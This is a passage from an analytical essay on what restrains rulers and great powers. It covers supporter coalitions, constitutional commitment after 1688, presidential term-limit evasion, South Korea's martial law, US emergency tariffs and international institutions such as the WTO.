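Myerson calls a group of supporters who can only do this a weak court. In a strong court, a general loss of confidence immediately brings a challenge. Cheating is then worth nothing to the ruler, who does better to keep paying and hold on to a position worth 100.

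A leader who wants power therefore has a reason to create a body that can remove him. In the same example, a ruler who deals with each captain separately, so that none learns when another goes unpaid, can credibly recruit a force only against rivals with at most about 12 captains. A weak court raises that limit to about 16, and a strong court raises it to 38. When leaders compete, those who have made it easier for their own supporters to overthrow them should tend to defeat the others.

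This is a reason why even an autocrat might obey rules, but the rules protect the captains, and the captains may be happy with a ruler who robs the rest of the island to pay them. Myerson thinks all other constitutions rest on such understandings between leaders and their supporters. If so, ordinary citizens have constitutional rights only when the supporters want them to. Perhaps the supporters want this because the leader needs many of them, or because the citizens themselves have become the supporters, as they do when leaders need votes.

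Supporters who can remove a ruler could also demand more than the minimum. Myerson considers an oligarchy in which all members share the income equally. Each new member takes a full share, so the oligarchs prefer to keep their group small. Against a rival with 30 captains, they would choose to have only 22 members, which gives them about a 39% chance of winning. A group that takes too much from its leader may therefore lose to one that takes less.

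Supporters may also hesitate to weaken a ruler they rely on. Ertürk (2019), in *Elite Collective Agency and the State*, describes elites who want to deter the state from abusing its power but also want it to discipline members who break ranks. A baron who helps bring down the king may be safer from royal abuse but lose the king's protection against other barons.

### Punishment by ordinary people

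Captains at court can restrain a ruler more easily than citizens scattered across a country can, because the captains know one another and can tell whether they have been paid. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, criticize most accounts of law for assuming either a government strong enough to punish offenders or people who already like to obey. They ask how law could work without either assumption, if ordinary people could punish offenders only by refusing to cooperate with them or damaging their reputations.

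If a king borrows from several merchants and fails to repay one of them, the others could refuse to lend to him again. But a merchant who refuses loses business, and the refusal achieves little if a competitor lends the money instead. The merchants may also disagree about whether the king defaulted or used a clause that lets him postpone repayment during a war. If half of them think the delay was lawful, he can still borrow from that half.

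Hadfield and Weingast conclude that decentralised punishment needs a shared public classification of what deserves punishment, and they argue that some institution must be able to state it. Custom alone can sometimes coordinate people, but an institution can rule on a new kind of loan or change an old rule when circumstances change. The institution doesn't need its own bailiffs if people expect one another to act on what it announces.

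They argue that this works only if the institution has some of the qualities that people usually admire in law for moral reasons, including stability, openness, universality and clarity. If the classification is unclear, the merchants can't predict which cases the others will punish. If it changes constantly, a merchant who makes a sacrifice to punish someone today can't count on the same protection next year. And a merchant whom the rules never protect has little reason to help enforce them for everyone else.

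The system can fail when two groups trust different authorities. Half the country may see the prosecution of a former president as lawful and the other half as persecution, and each expects its own side to act accordingly. A ruler can also take over the institution and have judges classify every abuse as lawful. Citizens can still see the abuse, but they can no longer rely on the ruling to know that others will object. Hadfield and Weingast admit that they don't yet know how to build such an order where none exists.

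### Can coordination explain everything?

A sceptic could say that these models fit any history, because they explain a tyrant's fall by coordination among citizens and his survival by the lack of it. An explanation that fits both outcomes is of little use unless it rules something out.

In Weingast's model, no limit on the ruler lasts if one of the two groups is confident of remaining the favourite, however well the constitution is written. Nor can citizens restrain the ruler in a single encounter, unless some of those bribed care about more than their own payoffs. By Przeworski's argument, a party will not hand over power peacefully if it has little hope at the polls, is likely to win a fight and would lose little by fighting. We can estimate all of these, at least roughly, before the election.

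In Myerson's model, a ruler who secretly cheats supporters one at a time cannot keep a large following against strong rivals, provided numbers matter enough in battle. Hadfield and Weingast argue that a legal order that relies on ordinary people to punish offenders cannot be stable if its rules are secret, erratic or one-sided. It would count against their theory if people of every faction in some country reliably enforced such rules against the powerful without a central authority forcing them to.

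Cason and Mui's experiment supported only part of Weingast's model. Rulers learned to attack one citizen at a time, as the model suggests. In the first ten rounds, 69% of attempts to rob both citizens met with joint resistance, and after that about 95% of violations targeted only one. But among subjects who played together repeatedly, resistance was most common early in a game and then declined. This fits Cason and Mui's account, in which citizens test whether they can trust one another, better than it fits Weingast's equilibrium, in which they defend each other.

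The sceptic is still right that two countries could have the same army, wealth and constitution and end up in different equilibria, because their citizens expect different things of one another. These expectations are hard to measure before a crisis, so the models are more useful for identifying where a constitution can't restrain the ruler than for predicting where it will.

### Need, detection and joint action

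All these forms of restraint require people to act together. In Cason and Mui's experiment, the two citizens jointly resisted in at most 4% of cases when the one who was bribed had not signalled an intention to resist, but in 48% to 70% of cases when both had. The ruler in the experiment couldn't read their messages. Cason and Mui suggest that real rulers have good reason to want to read such messages, and give the example of China's decision to make microblog users register under their real names. Even a social club can endanger a ruler if it lets people find out who would stand by them.

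People also have to detect the violation. In Myerson's court, thirty captains can protect one another because an unpaid captain can complain to the rest, and even an unexplained absence may warn them that something is wrong. If the ruler can keep them apart, each may go on serving without knowing that the others have gone unpaid. Secret arrests and subtle electoral fraud are likewise harder to detect than tanks outside parliament.

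Even people who see every violation and act in perfect unison can't restrain a ruler who doesn't need them. The ruler may need their labour rather than their swords or votes. Aldashev and Zanarone (2014), in *Endogenous Enforcement Institutions*, model a ruler who enforces contracts between an employer and a worker and could also seize what they earn. Nobody can punish this ruler by force, and the employer and worker can only stop producing, so the ruler has to weigh one large seizure against a steady flow of taxes. In data on former colonies, they found that better contract enforcement went with higher income and more foreign investment only where rulers were sufficiently constrained. This evidence is indirect, since they used historical conditions such as population density in the 1500s to separate cause from effect.

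A ruler's need for supporters also depends on how many enemies the ruler has. In Myerson's model, a ruler with a weak court can credibly promise supporters at most a share λ/(ρ + λ) of the island's income, even if their help makes victory certain. At the same discount rate as before, this limit is 80% if a challenger comes every five years and about 17% if one comes every hundred years. A ruler with a strong court can promise more, but only if the court's members can bring about a challenge themselves instead of waiting for one.

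Weingast's *The Political Impediments to Economic Reform* makes a similar point about interest groups in developing countries. Groups can protect themselves if the regime can't survive without their support. The regime can ignore its other supporters without becoming their enemy. If the regime grows more powerful or finds support elsewhere, a group may lose its protection without any change in the law.

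Weingast uses this to explain why groups with privileges often oppose economic reforms that could make everyone richer. The government can offer them generous compensation, but the reform may bring it new supporters. Once it no longer needs the privileged groups' support, they cannot make it pay what it promised.

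## How often do constitutions hold against the people at the top?

A government that promises compensation it may later refuse to pay is much like a king who borrows money. In 1617 James I of England borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10% interest. When the year was up, he paid the interest but demanded that the lenders renew the loan, and they didn't get their money back until 1628. In 1640 Charles I seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London for safety, and many of them went bankrupt. Charles II stopped payment on more than £1 million of debt in 1672.

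*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) argues that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 ended this. James II fled, and Parliament gave the crown to William and Mary on new terms. The article is a famous attempt to measure whether a constitution changed a ruler's conduct, and economic historians still disagree about it.

### England's kings and their lenders

Under the new rules, the king needed Parliament's consent to raise a tax or change the terms of a loan, and he could no longer dismiss judges for ruling against him. From 1694 he also borrowed through the new Bank of England. If he had stopped paying interest on an old loan, the Bank would have had to stop its own payments, and he would have had trouble using the money from a new loan.

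Lenders responded by quickly lending the government much more. North and Weingast put its debt at about £1 million in 1688 and nearly £17 million in 1697, or roughly 40% of national income. By 1720 it was £54 million. Interest on the long-term loans they list fell from 14% in 1693 to between 6% and 8% later in that decade, and to 3% in the 1730s. A borrower who suddenly wants many times as much money would normally have to pay a higher rate. The English government soon paid a lower one, so North and Weingast conclude that lenders thought it much less likely to cheat them.

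They give two reasons why the king kept the bargain. Parliament's side had already dethroned two kings, so the threat to remove a third was credible. Parliament also voted him enough money to fight France, so he had less reason to seize his subjects' property. But they add that the earlier uprising against Charles I would probably have failed if he had commanded a standing army, as the kings of France and Spain did. So England is weaker evidence than it looks that a constitution can restrain a ruler with an army.

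Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh challenged the evidence from interest rates. In *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt* (2006), they found that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars and instability. The rates moved with Dutch ones, and Britain didn't borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less. They concluded that institutional reform does not lower borrowing costs in the short run. In *Institutions, deficits, and wars*, they extended the comparison to other countries and to the 1990s, and again found that wars affected borrowing costs while reforms rarely had an immediate effect. Rates in London had also been falling for decades before 1688, at roughly the same pace as Amsterdam's, so some of the later decline might have happened without the revolution.

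Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, replies that the critics overlook the loans that lenders refused to make. Before the revolution, England had no long-term royal debt because lenders doubted that a king could raise the taxes to repay it, so there is no earlier long-term interest rate to observe. By Sussman and Yafeh's own figures, the rate on the new long-term debt fell from 13.5% in 1694 to 8.5% by 1699. Rates on short-term loans fell less, from about 10% to between 7% and 9%. Cox also points out that charging an untrustworthy king more interest gives him a stronger reason to default, so careful lenders protect themselves mostly by lending less. On this view, the amount borrowed is better evidence than the interest rate.

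The debt left over from Charles II's default also suggests that lenders trusted the new government more. Once Parliament authorised payments to resume, the yield investors required on this debt fell below its level under Charles, even though nobody had paid the interest for years.

Cox disagrees with North and Weingast about why the king behaved. He thinks removing a king was too dangerous to be a useful everyday threat, and that Parliament relied on money instead. It had granted Charles II and James II the customs revenue for life. It granted William the same revenue twice for six months, and later for a few years at a time.

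Cox measures the change by the share of a king's income that Parliament could threaten to end. If a king has a permanent income P and a further income T that expires in n years, and discounts the future at a rate r, that share is

T(1 + r)⁻ⁿ/(P + T).

William and Mary had an income of about £2.9 million a year. Cox counts £0.7 million of it as permanent, while the other £2.2 million could end within a year. At a discount rate of 10%, the threat to end it was worth £2 million, or 69% of their income. The figure for James II was 7%. In terms of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, William had far more to lose than James if cooperation ended.

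Parliament used the same power to take control of borrowing. The loans it authorised each year rose from about 5% of royal income under James II to 75% in the first years of William and Mary. War with France caused part of the rise, but the figure was still 46% in 1699 and 1700, after the war had ended. Parliament could also withhold money until the king dismissed a minister it disliked. This was much safer than overthrowing the king or leaving his troops unpaid during a campaign.

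We probably can't settle this dispute with interest rates. In the early 1690s the king of France, who didn't answer to a parliament, was paying about 5%. Lenders may trust a king because he is bound by rules or because he can tax his subjects whenever he likes, and we can't tell which from a low rate. William's dealings with Parliament are better evidence. According to Cox, he refused for years to share control of new debt and agreed only in 1693, when he badly needed money for the war and some of his customs revenue was about to expire. We would expect him to resist a limit like this if the new rules were binding.

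### Presidents who reach the end of their terms

Term limits offer many more cases than England, and compliance is easier to check. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) tried to cover every country that had limited its president's terms at any time since 2000. They found 234 cases, in 106 countries, in which a president's permitted time in office ended before August 2018. For each country, they used news reports and earlier research to determine whether and how the president tried to stay, and what happened.

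They report that about a third of presidents who reached their term limit tried to stay in office, or about half if we leave out the strongest democracies. They count 60 attempts, of which 40 succeeded, but 60 out of 234 would be closer to a quarter than a third.

| Main strategy | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
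| Have a court reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor and control them | 6 | 2 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |

Versteeg and colleagues found that none of these presidents simply ignored the constitution, although an earlier survey had found nine who did so between 1870 and 1993. They think this is because term limits are so clear. China's government routinely violates the free speech clause of its constitution and has never amended it. But when Xi Jinping wanted the option of staying beyond ten years, the legislature formally removed the limit, with 2,958 of 2,964 votes in favour. This fits Weingast's idea that a precise rule helps people coordinate, since even a very powerful leader avoided breaking it openly. It also shows that the rule gives little protection when a leader controls the body that can change it.

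"Not ignoring" the constitution is a low standard in some of these cases. In 2009 President Mamadou Tandja of Niger planned a referendum to give himself three more years, although the constitution barred any amendment to its term limit. When the Constitutional Court ruled against him, he dismissed the judges, appointed new ones and governed by decree. He won the referendum, but the opposition boycotted it, unions and other groups protested, and foreign governments cut off aid. The army overthrew him in February 2010.

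Most of the presidents who failed had tried to amend the constitution, and 12 of those 15 met unexpected resistance. Four of the 12 gave up quickly, while the other eight pressed on, often by harassing their opponents. In Paraguay, President Horacio Cartes had the support of his own party and two opposition groups for an amendment in 2017. But protesters set fire to part of the Congress building, the Catholic Church opposed him, and he announced in a letter to the archbishop that he wouldn't run. In Burkina Faso, tens of thousands of people protested against President Blaise Compaoré's plan in 2014 and burned the parliament. The army then forced him out after 27 years in power.

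Presidents may misjudge their chances because people under an authoritarian government often hide what they think of it. A small protest can show opponents how many others agree with them, and an amendment gives them a date and a common complaint to rally around. A president's own party can also turn against him, as happened in Zambia and Nigeria. In Malawi, eight members of President Bakili Muluzi's party campaigned against his first amendment, which fell three votes short of the two-thirds it needed.

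Courts did much less to stop presidents. Versteeg and colleagues say that only Colombia's Constitutional Court has ever halted an attempt, and that courts helped in 30% of the successful ones. Their account of Guatemala suggests a second case. The constitution barred the president's close relatives from succeeding him, so his wife divorced him in 2011 in order to run, but the Supreme Court still kept her off the ballot. Such rulings are rare, though, and a president who has been in office for years has often helped choose the judges.

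President Álvaro Uribe of Colombia had already won an amendment allowing him a second term, and the Constitutional Court had approved it. In 2010 he wanted a referendum on a third. The court blocked it, ruling by seven votes to two that it had procedural defects and by five to four that it would in effect replace the constitution. Some reports had put Uribe's approval as high as 90%. The judges could not force him out, but he stepped down and gave up a good chance of four more years. He may have expected that defying the court would turn many of his supporters against him, but we don't know how many would have stayed loyal.

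### The presidents who never tried

The two-thirds success rate among presidents who tried to stay past their term limits understates how well those limits work, because it leaves out presidents who wanted to stay but expected to fail and didn't try. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana later admitted that he had wanted another term and hadn't pursued it because he knew it would never succeed. Versteeg and colleagues reasonably don't count this as an attempt, but it is still a case of a term limit restraining a president.

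If only the 60 presidents who tried to stay in office wanted to, something stopped 20 of them, or 33%. If all 234 wanted to stay, something stopped 194, or 83%. The true share is presumably somewhere in between, since some presidents are tired, ill or happy to retire, and we can't find out how many by counting attempts.

The attempts show the same kind of selection. All 16 amendments that Versteeg and colleagues classify as abolishing term limits succeeded, while 11 of the 15 that would have added a single term failed. (Muluzi first tried to abolish the limit, so they seem to have classified him by his second, more modest attempt.) Presidents who were confident of getting their way probably tried to abolish the limit, while those who were less sure asked for only one more term. This is more likely than voters and legislators objecting more to one extra term than to an unlimited number.

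Selection can also make a constitution look stronger than it is. A president who leaves on time may be following a custom, as American presidents did for well over a century before the constitution limited them to two terms. Others may leave because their party insists on rotating the office. Countries that expect presidents to leave may also be more likely to adopt term limits. Versteeg and colleagues say that nobody has estimated how much the limits themselves cause presidents to leave on time.

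Failed attempts to stay in office are better evidence than on-time departures, because we know those presidents wanted to stay. In many of these cases protesters used the constitution to argue that the president was acting illegally and had to leave, although some might have protested even without a written limit.

### How long constitutions last, and which rights matter

A constitution can also fail altogether. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied national constitutions written since 1789 and estimated that a typical one lasts about 19 years. Constitutions tended to last longer if they were easier to amend, were more detailed, and had more groups take part in making them. A paper by Sonia Mittal and Barry Weingast, included in PolicyEd's reading list *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?*, cites Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's research for a similar figure for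 democracies, a median lifespan of only 16 years.

These figures don't measure how often rulers break the rules. A country may replace its constitution peacefully because most people want a better one, and a dictator may keep an old constitution for decades because it never gets in his way. But the risk of collapse affects whether people will make sacrifices for a democracy. If that risk is the same every year and half of democracies fail within 16 years, it is about 4% a year, and a democracy has an 84% chance of surviving another four-year term. A party that has just lost an election should therefore discount its hopes of winning the next one by at least 16%, even if it is otherwise perfectly patient. When a democracy looks less likely to survive, the loser has more reason to fight now, which further raises the risk of collapse.

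Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg compared countries' constitutions with how their governments treated people, to see whether governments behave better when a constitution promises particular rights. Rights to form unions and political parties were associated with better treatment in practice, but political rights that people mostly use as individuals, such as free expression and freedom of movement, were not. In separate work, they found little evidence that constitutional bans on torture reduced torture, that promises of healthcare and education raised spending on them, or that courts made much difference to whether governments respected rights.

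Chilton and Versteeg attribute the difference to who can respond to a violation. A union already has members, money and leaders whose jobs depend on its survival, so it can fight back when the government attacks it. Someone the police torture in secret may have nobody to fight for them. This fits the models in which citizens have to act together, and the cases in which broad coalitions stopped presidents from extending their terms. But countries with strong unions are also more likely to put a right to unionise in their constitutions. Chilton and Versteeg used several statistical methods to deal with this problem, but it is hard to rule out completely with data of this kind.

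### Martial law in South Korea

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law late on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it. Some members climbed over fences to get into the building, while their staff blocked corridors with furniture and crowds gathered outside. Of the Assembly's 300 members, 190 reached the chamber, including 18 from Yoon's party, and all of them voted to end martial law. Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it.

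The members who voted had no troops, and Yoon was commander-in-chief. The head of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag members out of the chamber. The soldiers never did. If they had been willing to, the vote might not have taken place, and the clause about lifting martial law would have been of little use.

The Assembly needed 200 votes to impeach Yoon, and the opposition had 192. On 14 December some members of his own party voted with the opposition, and the motion passed with 204. In early January his security guards stopped investigators from arresting him at his residence. When the police returned in much larger numbers less than two weeks later, most of the guards offered no resistance, and the investigators took him into custody. The Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office in April 2025, and in February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced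 him to life in prison for leading an insurrection.

Few leaders have lost so much by giving way to a constitution, although Yoon may not have expected all of this when he lifted martial law. But he wasn't an especially strong president. He was unpopular, his opponents controlled the Assembly, and he seems to have misjudged how many people would carry out his orders. A popular president with a majority in the Assembly might never have faced a vote to end martial law, and might not have needed martial law to get his way.

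### Emergency tariffs in the United States

In 2025 President Trump used a 1977 law on economic emergencies to impose tariffs on imports from most of the world. Businesses that had to pay them sued. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the law did not allow the president to impose tariffs. By then the government had collected well over $100 billion in tariffs under the law.

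Trump attacked the justices who had ruled against him, but he ended the emergency tariffs. The Court couldn't have sent anyone to the ports to stop customs officers from collecting them, since those officers work for the president. But to keep collecting them, he would have needed thousands of officials to take money that the Court had just said the government had no right to. Importers would have gone back to court for every payment, and some officials might have refused.

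Obeying the ruling also took fairly little from Trump, who kept much of his tariff policy, at least for a time. On the day of the ruling he announced a new 10% tariff on most imports under a different law, from 1974, which caps such tariffs at 15% and ends them after 150 days unless Congress extends them. He did lose the power to impose a tariff of any size on any country overnight, which he had used as a threat in negotiations, and the government faced claims for refunds. So his compliance is much weaker evidence than Uribe's departure from office in Colombia that a court can bind a president.

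## What restrains the strongest states when there is no world government?

The emergency tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down had also broken promises to other countries. As a member of the World Trade Organization (WTO), the United States had agreed to limits on its tariffs, and many of the new tariffs were far above those limits. China and Canada filed complaints with the WTO early in 2025, but the United States kept collecting the tariffs. It stopped a year later because American businesses had sued in American courts and won.

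### The realist case

Realists, who explain what states do mainly by their power and their fear of one another, would expect this. Hans Morgenthau, a founder of the school in the United States, pointed out that international law leaves enforcement to the victim. A victim stronger than the violator can defend its rights, while a weaker one has to hope that a powerful ally will help. He added that a great power can invent a violation as an excuse to attack a small country. But he thought that states follow most international law without enforcement, because it suits nearly all of them.

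Great powers also have a large influence on the rules. Goldsmith and Levinson cite the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which lets the countries that already had such weapons keep them, and the United Nations Charter, which gives five countries a veto in the Security Council. They suggest that Morgenthau would have seen NATO's bombing of Kosovo in 1999 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003 as proof that powerful countries ignore even a charter they wrote themselves.

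The realist John Mearsheimer argued in the 1990s that international institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and have little independent effect. In *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026), he traces great-power competition over the past 226 years and concludes that it is endemic to the modern system of states. According to a summary in the magazine India's World, he attributes nine great-power wars to the long period when there were several great powers, and notes that the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly. A realist would credit their restraint more to the balance of power and nuclear weapons than to the UN Charter.

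### Why restraint might pay

In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, Keohane and Lisa Martin (1995) objected to Mearsheimer that it is odd for powerful governments to spend so much on institutions if institutions have so little effect. Mearsheimer had suggested that American policymakers were blinded by their dislike of realism.

Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) had already set out the main alternative to realism. Keohane accepts that states are selfish and that nobody can enforce agreements between them. He uses the term "international regimes" for the rules and shared expectations that govern an area such as trade, and compares them to the unwritten understandings among a few large firms. No court would enforce such an understanding, but each firm knows what the others expect and what will happen if it cheats.

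Keohane argues that international regimes turn a single prisoner's dilemma into a repeated one. For example, without a trade regime, a government's discriminatory tariff on one neighbour's cheese would cause a dispute only about cheese. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, the same tariff was a violation that justified retaliation and made other members doubt the government's promises on other goods.

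Regimes also provide information. A government considering an agreement is like someone buying a used car, who knows less about it than the seller and may turn down a good deal for fear of a bad one. A regime gives governments a standard for judging one another's conduct, and often a staff that supplies the same information to all of them. Keohane thinks open governments have an advantage in making agreements. Foreigners can see how the American government makes decisions, partly through the leaks its officials complain about, so they have more reason to believe its promises.

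Reputation restrains a country less when others can't avoid dealing with it, and few countries can do without the American market or Chinese factories. Keohane's argument therefore works best when a great power wants something it can't easily take, such as many countries' willing cooperation over many years.

### What a high rate of compliance can hide

In the early 1990s, a group of lawyers and political scientists found that states kept most of their treaties with very little enforcement. They blamed most violations on unclear wording, governments too poor or disorganised to comply, and unexpected social or economic changes. They advised helping violators and talking to them instead of punishing them.

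In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75% has done any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds few in either. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras whose rehearsals were cut may have switched from Mahler to Haydn, which is easier to play.

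States choose which treaties to join, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. Downs and colleagues therefore look at a treaty's depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

They illustrate the argument with two countries that each charge tariffs of 100% and negotiate an equal cut. A bigger cut benefits both, but the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit. With a discount factor of 0.95, the countries can sustain a 5% cut by threatening to return to high tariffs for two periods. Even if they threaten to retaliate forever, the deepest cut they can sustain is about 37%. Countries that can't punish one another severely will therefore settle for shallow treaties and rarely break them.

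American and Soviet arms control fits this well. The first agreement limiting nuclear missiles, in 1972, froze land-based launchers at roughly the number each side already had or was building. The second, in 1979, allowed each side to increase its nuclear weapons by 50% to 70%. Later treaties made real cuts, and the strategic arms treaty of 1991 cut the warheads it covered by 40%, but the Soviet Union was collapsing and might have cut its arsenal anyway.

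The naval treaty the great powers signed in Washington in 1922 was much deeper, and they cheated on it. The United States converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons, though the limit was 33,000. Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded their announced size by about 20%. The United States failed to notice most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding properly to those it knew about. Unclear wording or a lack of money can't easily explain such violations.

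Some treaties can bind states, and Downs and colleagues don't show otherwise. They called the Montreal Protocol of 1987 shallow, because countries had made most of their cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals before it was ratified. Governments later amended it to require a complete phase-out of the main chemicals, and they have very largely carried this out. But because the protocol also restricts trade with countries that stay outside it, its success supports their view that deep cooperation needs enforcement.

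### Limits in exchange for followers

A great power may accept limits even when nobody can punish it, if doing so persuades weaker states to follow its lead. John Ikenberry, a political scientist at Princeton, developed this idea in *After Victory* (2001), a study of how the winners of major wars rebuilt international order. The winner is much stronger than the other states but expects its advantage to fade. The losers and the weaker allies fear that the winner will either dominate or abandon them. Ikenberry argues that the winner can offer to use its power through institutions in which the others have a voice, and in return they accept an order that will still favour the winner when it is weaker. In a review of the book, Talbert (2019) calls it a paradox that the winners who limited themselves this way were the most successful.

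A rough calculation shows when the exchange is worthwhile. Suppose dominating everyone is worth 10 to the winner at its peak and 3 after it declines, while a more restrained order is worth 8 and then 6. By choosing restraint, the winner gives up 2 at first and gains 3 later, which is worthwhile if it values the later period at least two thirds as much as the first. If the winner never declines, domination stays at 10 and restraint at 8, so domination is better however patient the winner is. A power that expects to stay on top needs another reason to hold back, such as wanting help that it can't compel.

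The weaker states must also believe that the winner won't change its mind. Ikenberry thinks democracies are more convincing because outsiders can see how they make decisions and can lobby them. He considers the American-led order after 1945 the most successful example. The American alliances didn't weaken when the Soviet Union collapsed, though many realists had expected them to because the threat that had created them was gone. Ikenberry's *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* credits institutions that bind the members together. But the survival of an alliance shows only that its members found it useful. We also need to know whether the United States gave up anything it badly wanted.

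In 2003 the United States and Britain sought a Security Council resolution authorising the invasion of Iraq, failed to find the votes, and invaded anyway. France and Germany objected but could not stop them. Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from Turkish soil, which complicated the invasion but didn't prevent it. Ikenberry (2019), in *Reflections on After Victory*, revisits his earlier argument in light of that war and China's rise.

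American governments also hoped that institutions would moderate China and Russia. Stacie Goddard argues in *The Outsiders* (2022) that membership has historically given countries that want to overturn an order more allies, legitimacy and leverage over their trading partners. Membership can still influence how they try to overturn the order, but that is much less than policymakers hoped for.

David Lake's *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009) argues that many weaker states have accepted a stronger state's authority over part of their policy in return for protection. On his account, the world as a whole is anarchic but contains many partial hierarchies. Lake estimated how subordinate each country was to the United States from factors including American troops on its soil, its other alliances, its trade and its exchange rate. More subordinate countries spent a smaller share of their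 income on defence and were more likely to join American-led wars.

In Lake's account, follower states are certainly restrained. When Britain and France invaded Egypt in 1956 against American wishes, the United States blocked the loan that Britain needed to support the pound until the two agreed to leave. It is less certain that the leader is restrained. Lake expects the leader to hold back because followers who feel exploited will withdraw their consent. But a country that has let its army shrink under American protection can't easily withdraw its consent, and the better the exchange has worked, the longer the country will take to rearm.

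### Two great powers in court

In early 1984 the CIA mined Nicaragua's harbours as part of an American campaign to help the contras, rebels fighting the country's left-wing government. Nicaragua sued in the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. When the court decided it could hear the case, the United States stopped taking part, and later withdrew its general consent to be sued there. In June 1986 the court ruled that the United States had used force unlawfully and owed Nicaragua compensation. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply, and Congress approved another $100 million for the contras that year. The United States never paid the compensation, and a friendlier Nicaraguan government dropped the claim in 1991.

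The mining stopped in the spring of 1984, before the court had issued any order. After the mining became public, the Senate voted 84 to 12 against funding it. That autumn Congress cut off all military aid to the contras for two years, although White House officials secretly found other money for them. Congress did more to limit the campaign than the court in The Hague did, though not reliably.

The Philippines took China to arbitration in 2013 under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which both had ratified. China refused to take part. In July 2016 the five arbitrators unanimously rejected China's claim to historic rights over the resources of most of the South China Sea. They also found that China had built an artificial island on Mischief Reef, in waters where only the Philippines had the right to build one. China declared the award null and void. It has kept the island, which has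 a military runway, and its coast guard has repeatedly fired water cannon at Philippine vessels.

China did comply with one part of the award for a while. The arbitrators had ruled that it couldn't keep Filipinos from their traditional fishing grounds at Scarborough Shoal, and in late 2016 it let some of them return. By then the Philippines had a new president, Rodrigo Duterte, who had set the award aside and was asking China for investment. The concession looks more like a reward for him than obedience to the arbitrators. China later drove Philippine boats away again, and in 2025 it announced a nature reserve at the shoal.

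Other governments can cite the award, and more of them now call on China to respect it, but none has tried to make China leave Mischief Reef.

### Trade rulings, with and without a working court

Great powers have a better record in trade, and governments designed the WTO to be harder to defy than other international courts. Under GATT, a government that lost a case could block the ruling, and members had authorised retaliation only once. After 1995, a ruling took effect unless every member, including the winner, rejected it. The loser could appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, and if it lost again and didn't comply, the winner could get permission to impose trade sanctions. Downs and colleagues saw this as support for their argument, because governments strengthened enforcement when they agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers.

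The United States lost many cases and changed its policy in most of them, though often slowly. Its response in the hard cases depended a good deal on who had won.

| Measure the United States lost over | What the winner could do | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| Steel tariffs (2003) | The European Union was ready to tax $2.2 billion of American goods | Removed the tariffs within a month, over a year early |
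| Tax breaks for exporters (2000) | The EU could tax $4 billion of goods a year, and began to in 2004 | Repealed the tax breaks later in 2004, with a delay |
| Cotton subsidies (2005) | Brazil could tax American goods and suspend patents | Paid Brazil's cotton industry about $147 million a year instead of ending them |
| Ban on online gambling (2005) | Antigua and Barbuda could suspend $21 million of intellectual property rights a year | Kept the ban |
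| Steel and aluminium tariffs (2022) | No authorised sanctions, because the Appellate Body had no members | Appealed, and kept the tariffs |

Antigua and the EU had the same rights under the rules. But Antigua has about 100,000 people, and its sanctions would hardly have affected the American economy. Morgenthau would have predicted the difference in outcome. The steel case also supports Keohane, because the ruling let the EU threaten sanctions without breaking the rules. The EU chose goods from states that mattered in the next presidential election, such as Florida oranges. The ruling was probably only part of the reason President Bush lifted the tariffs. He said they had done their job, and American manufacturers that used steel had also been complaining about them.

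Appointments to the Appellate Body need the agreement of every WTO member. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked them all, arguing that the judges were inventing obligations that the United States had never accepted. By December 2019 the body had fewer than the three judges it needed to hear a new appeal. The Biden administration kept up the block. A government that loses a case can now stop it by filing an appeal that no one can hear. The United States has done this, as have weaker countries such as Indonesia.

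The United States would have had little reason to disable the WTO's appeals court if it could have ignored the court's rulings without consequence, so the rulings must have burdened it in some way. But it disabled the court easily, and the other members couldn't stop it. The EU, China and others have since set up a substitute for appeals among themselves, which now covers more than fifty WTO members but doesn't bind the United States.

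With no working court, each country's response to the American tariffs of 2025 depended on what it could do for itself. China raised its own tariffs and restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American carmakers and weapons manufacturers needed. In May the United States cut its new tariffs on Chinese goods from 145% to 30%. The EU prepared sanctions but didn't use them, and in July it accepted a 15% tariff on most of its exports.

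### Venezuela and Greenland

In January 2026 the United States threatened or attacked two much weaker opponents within three weeks. On 3 January American aircraft bombed targets around Caracas while special forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him to New York to face drug charges. The UN Charter forbids using force against another state except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. The American government called the raid a law enforcement operation. The Security Council met two days later, but the United States could veto any resolution against it. When The New York Times asked President Trump that week whether anything limited his power abroad, he said that only his own morality and mind could stop him.

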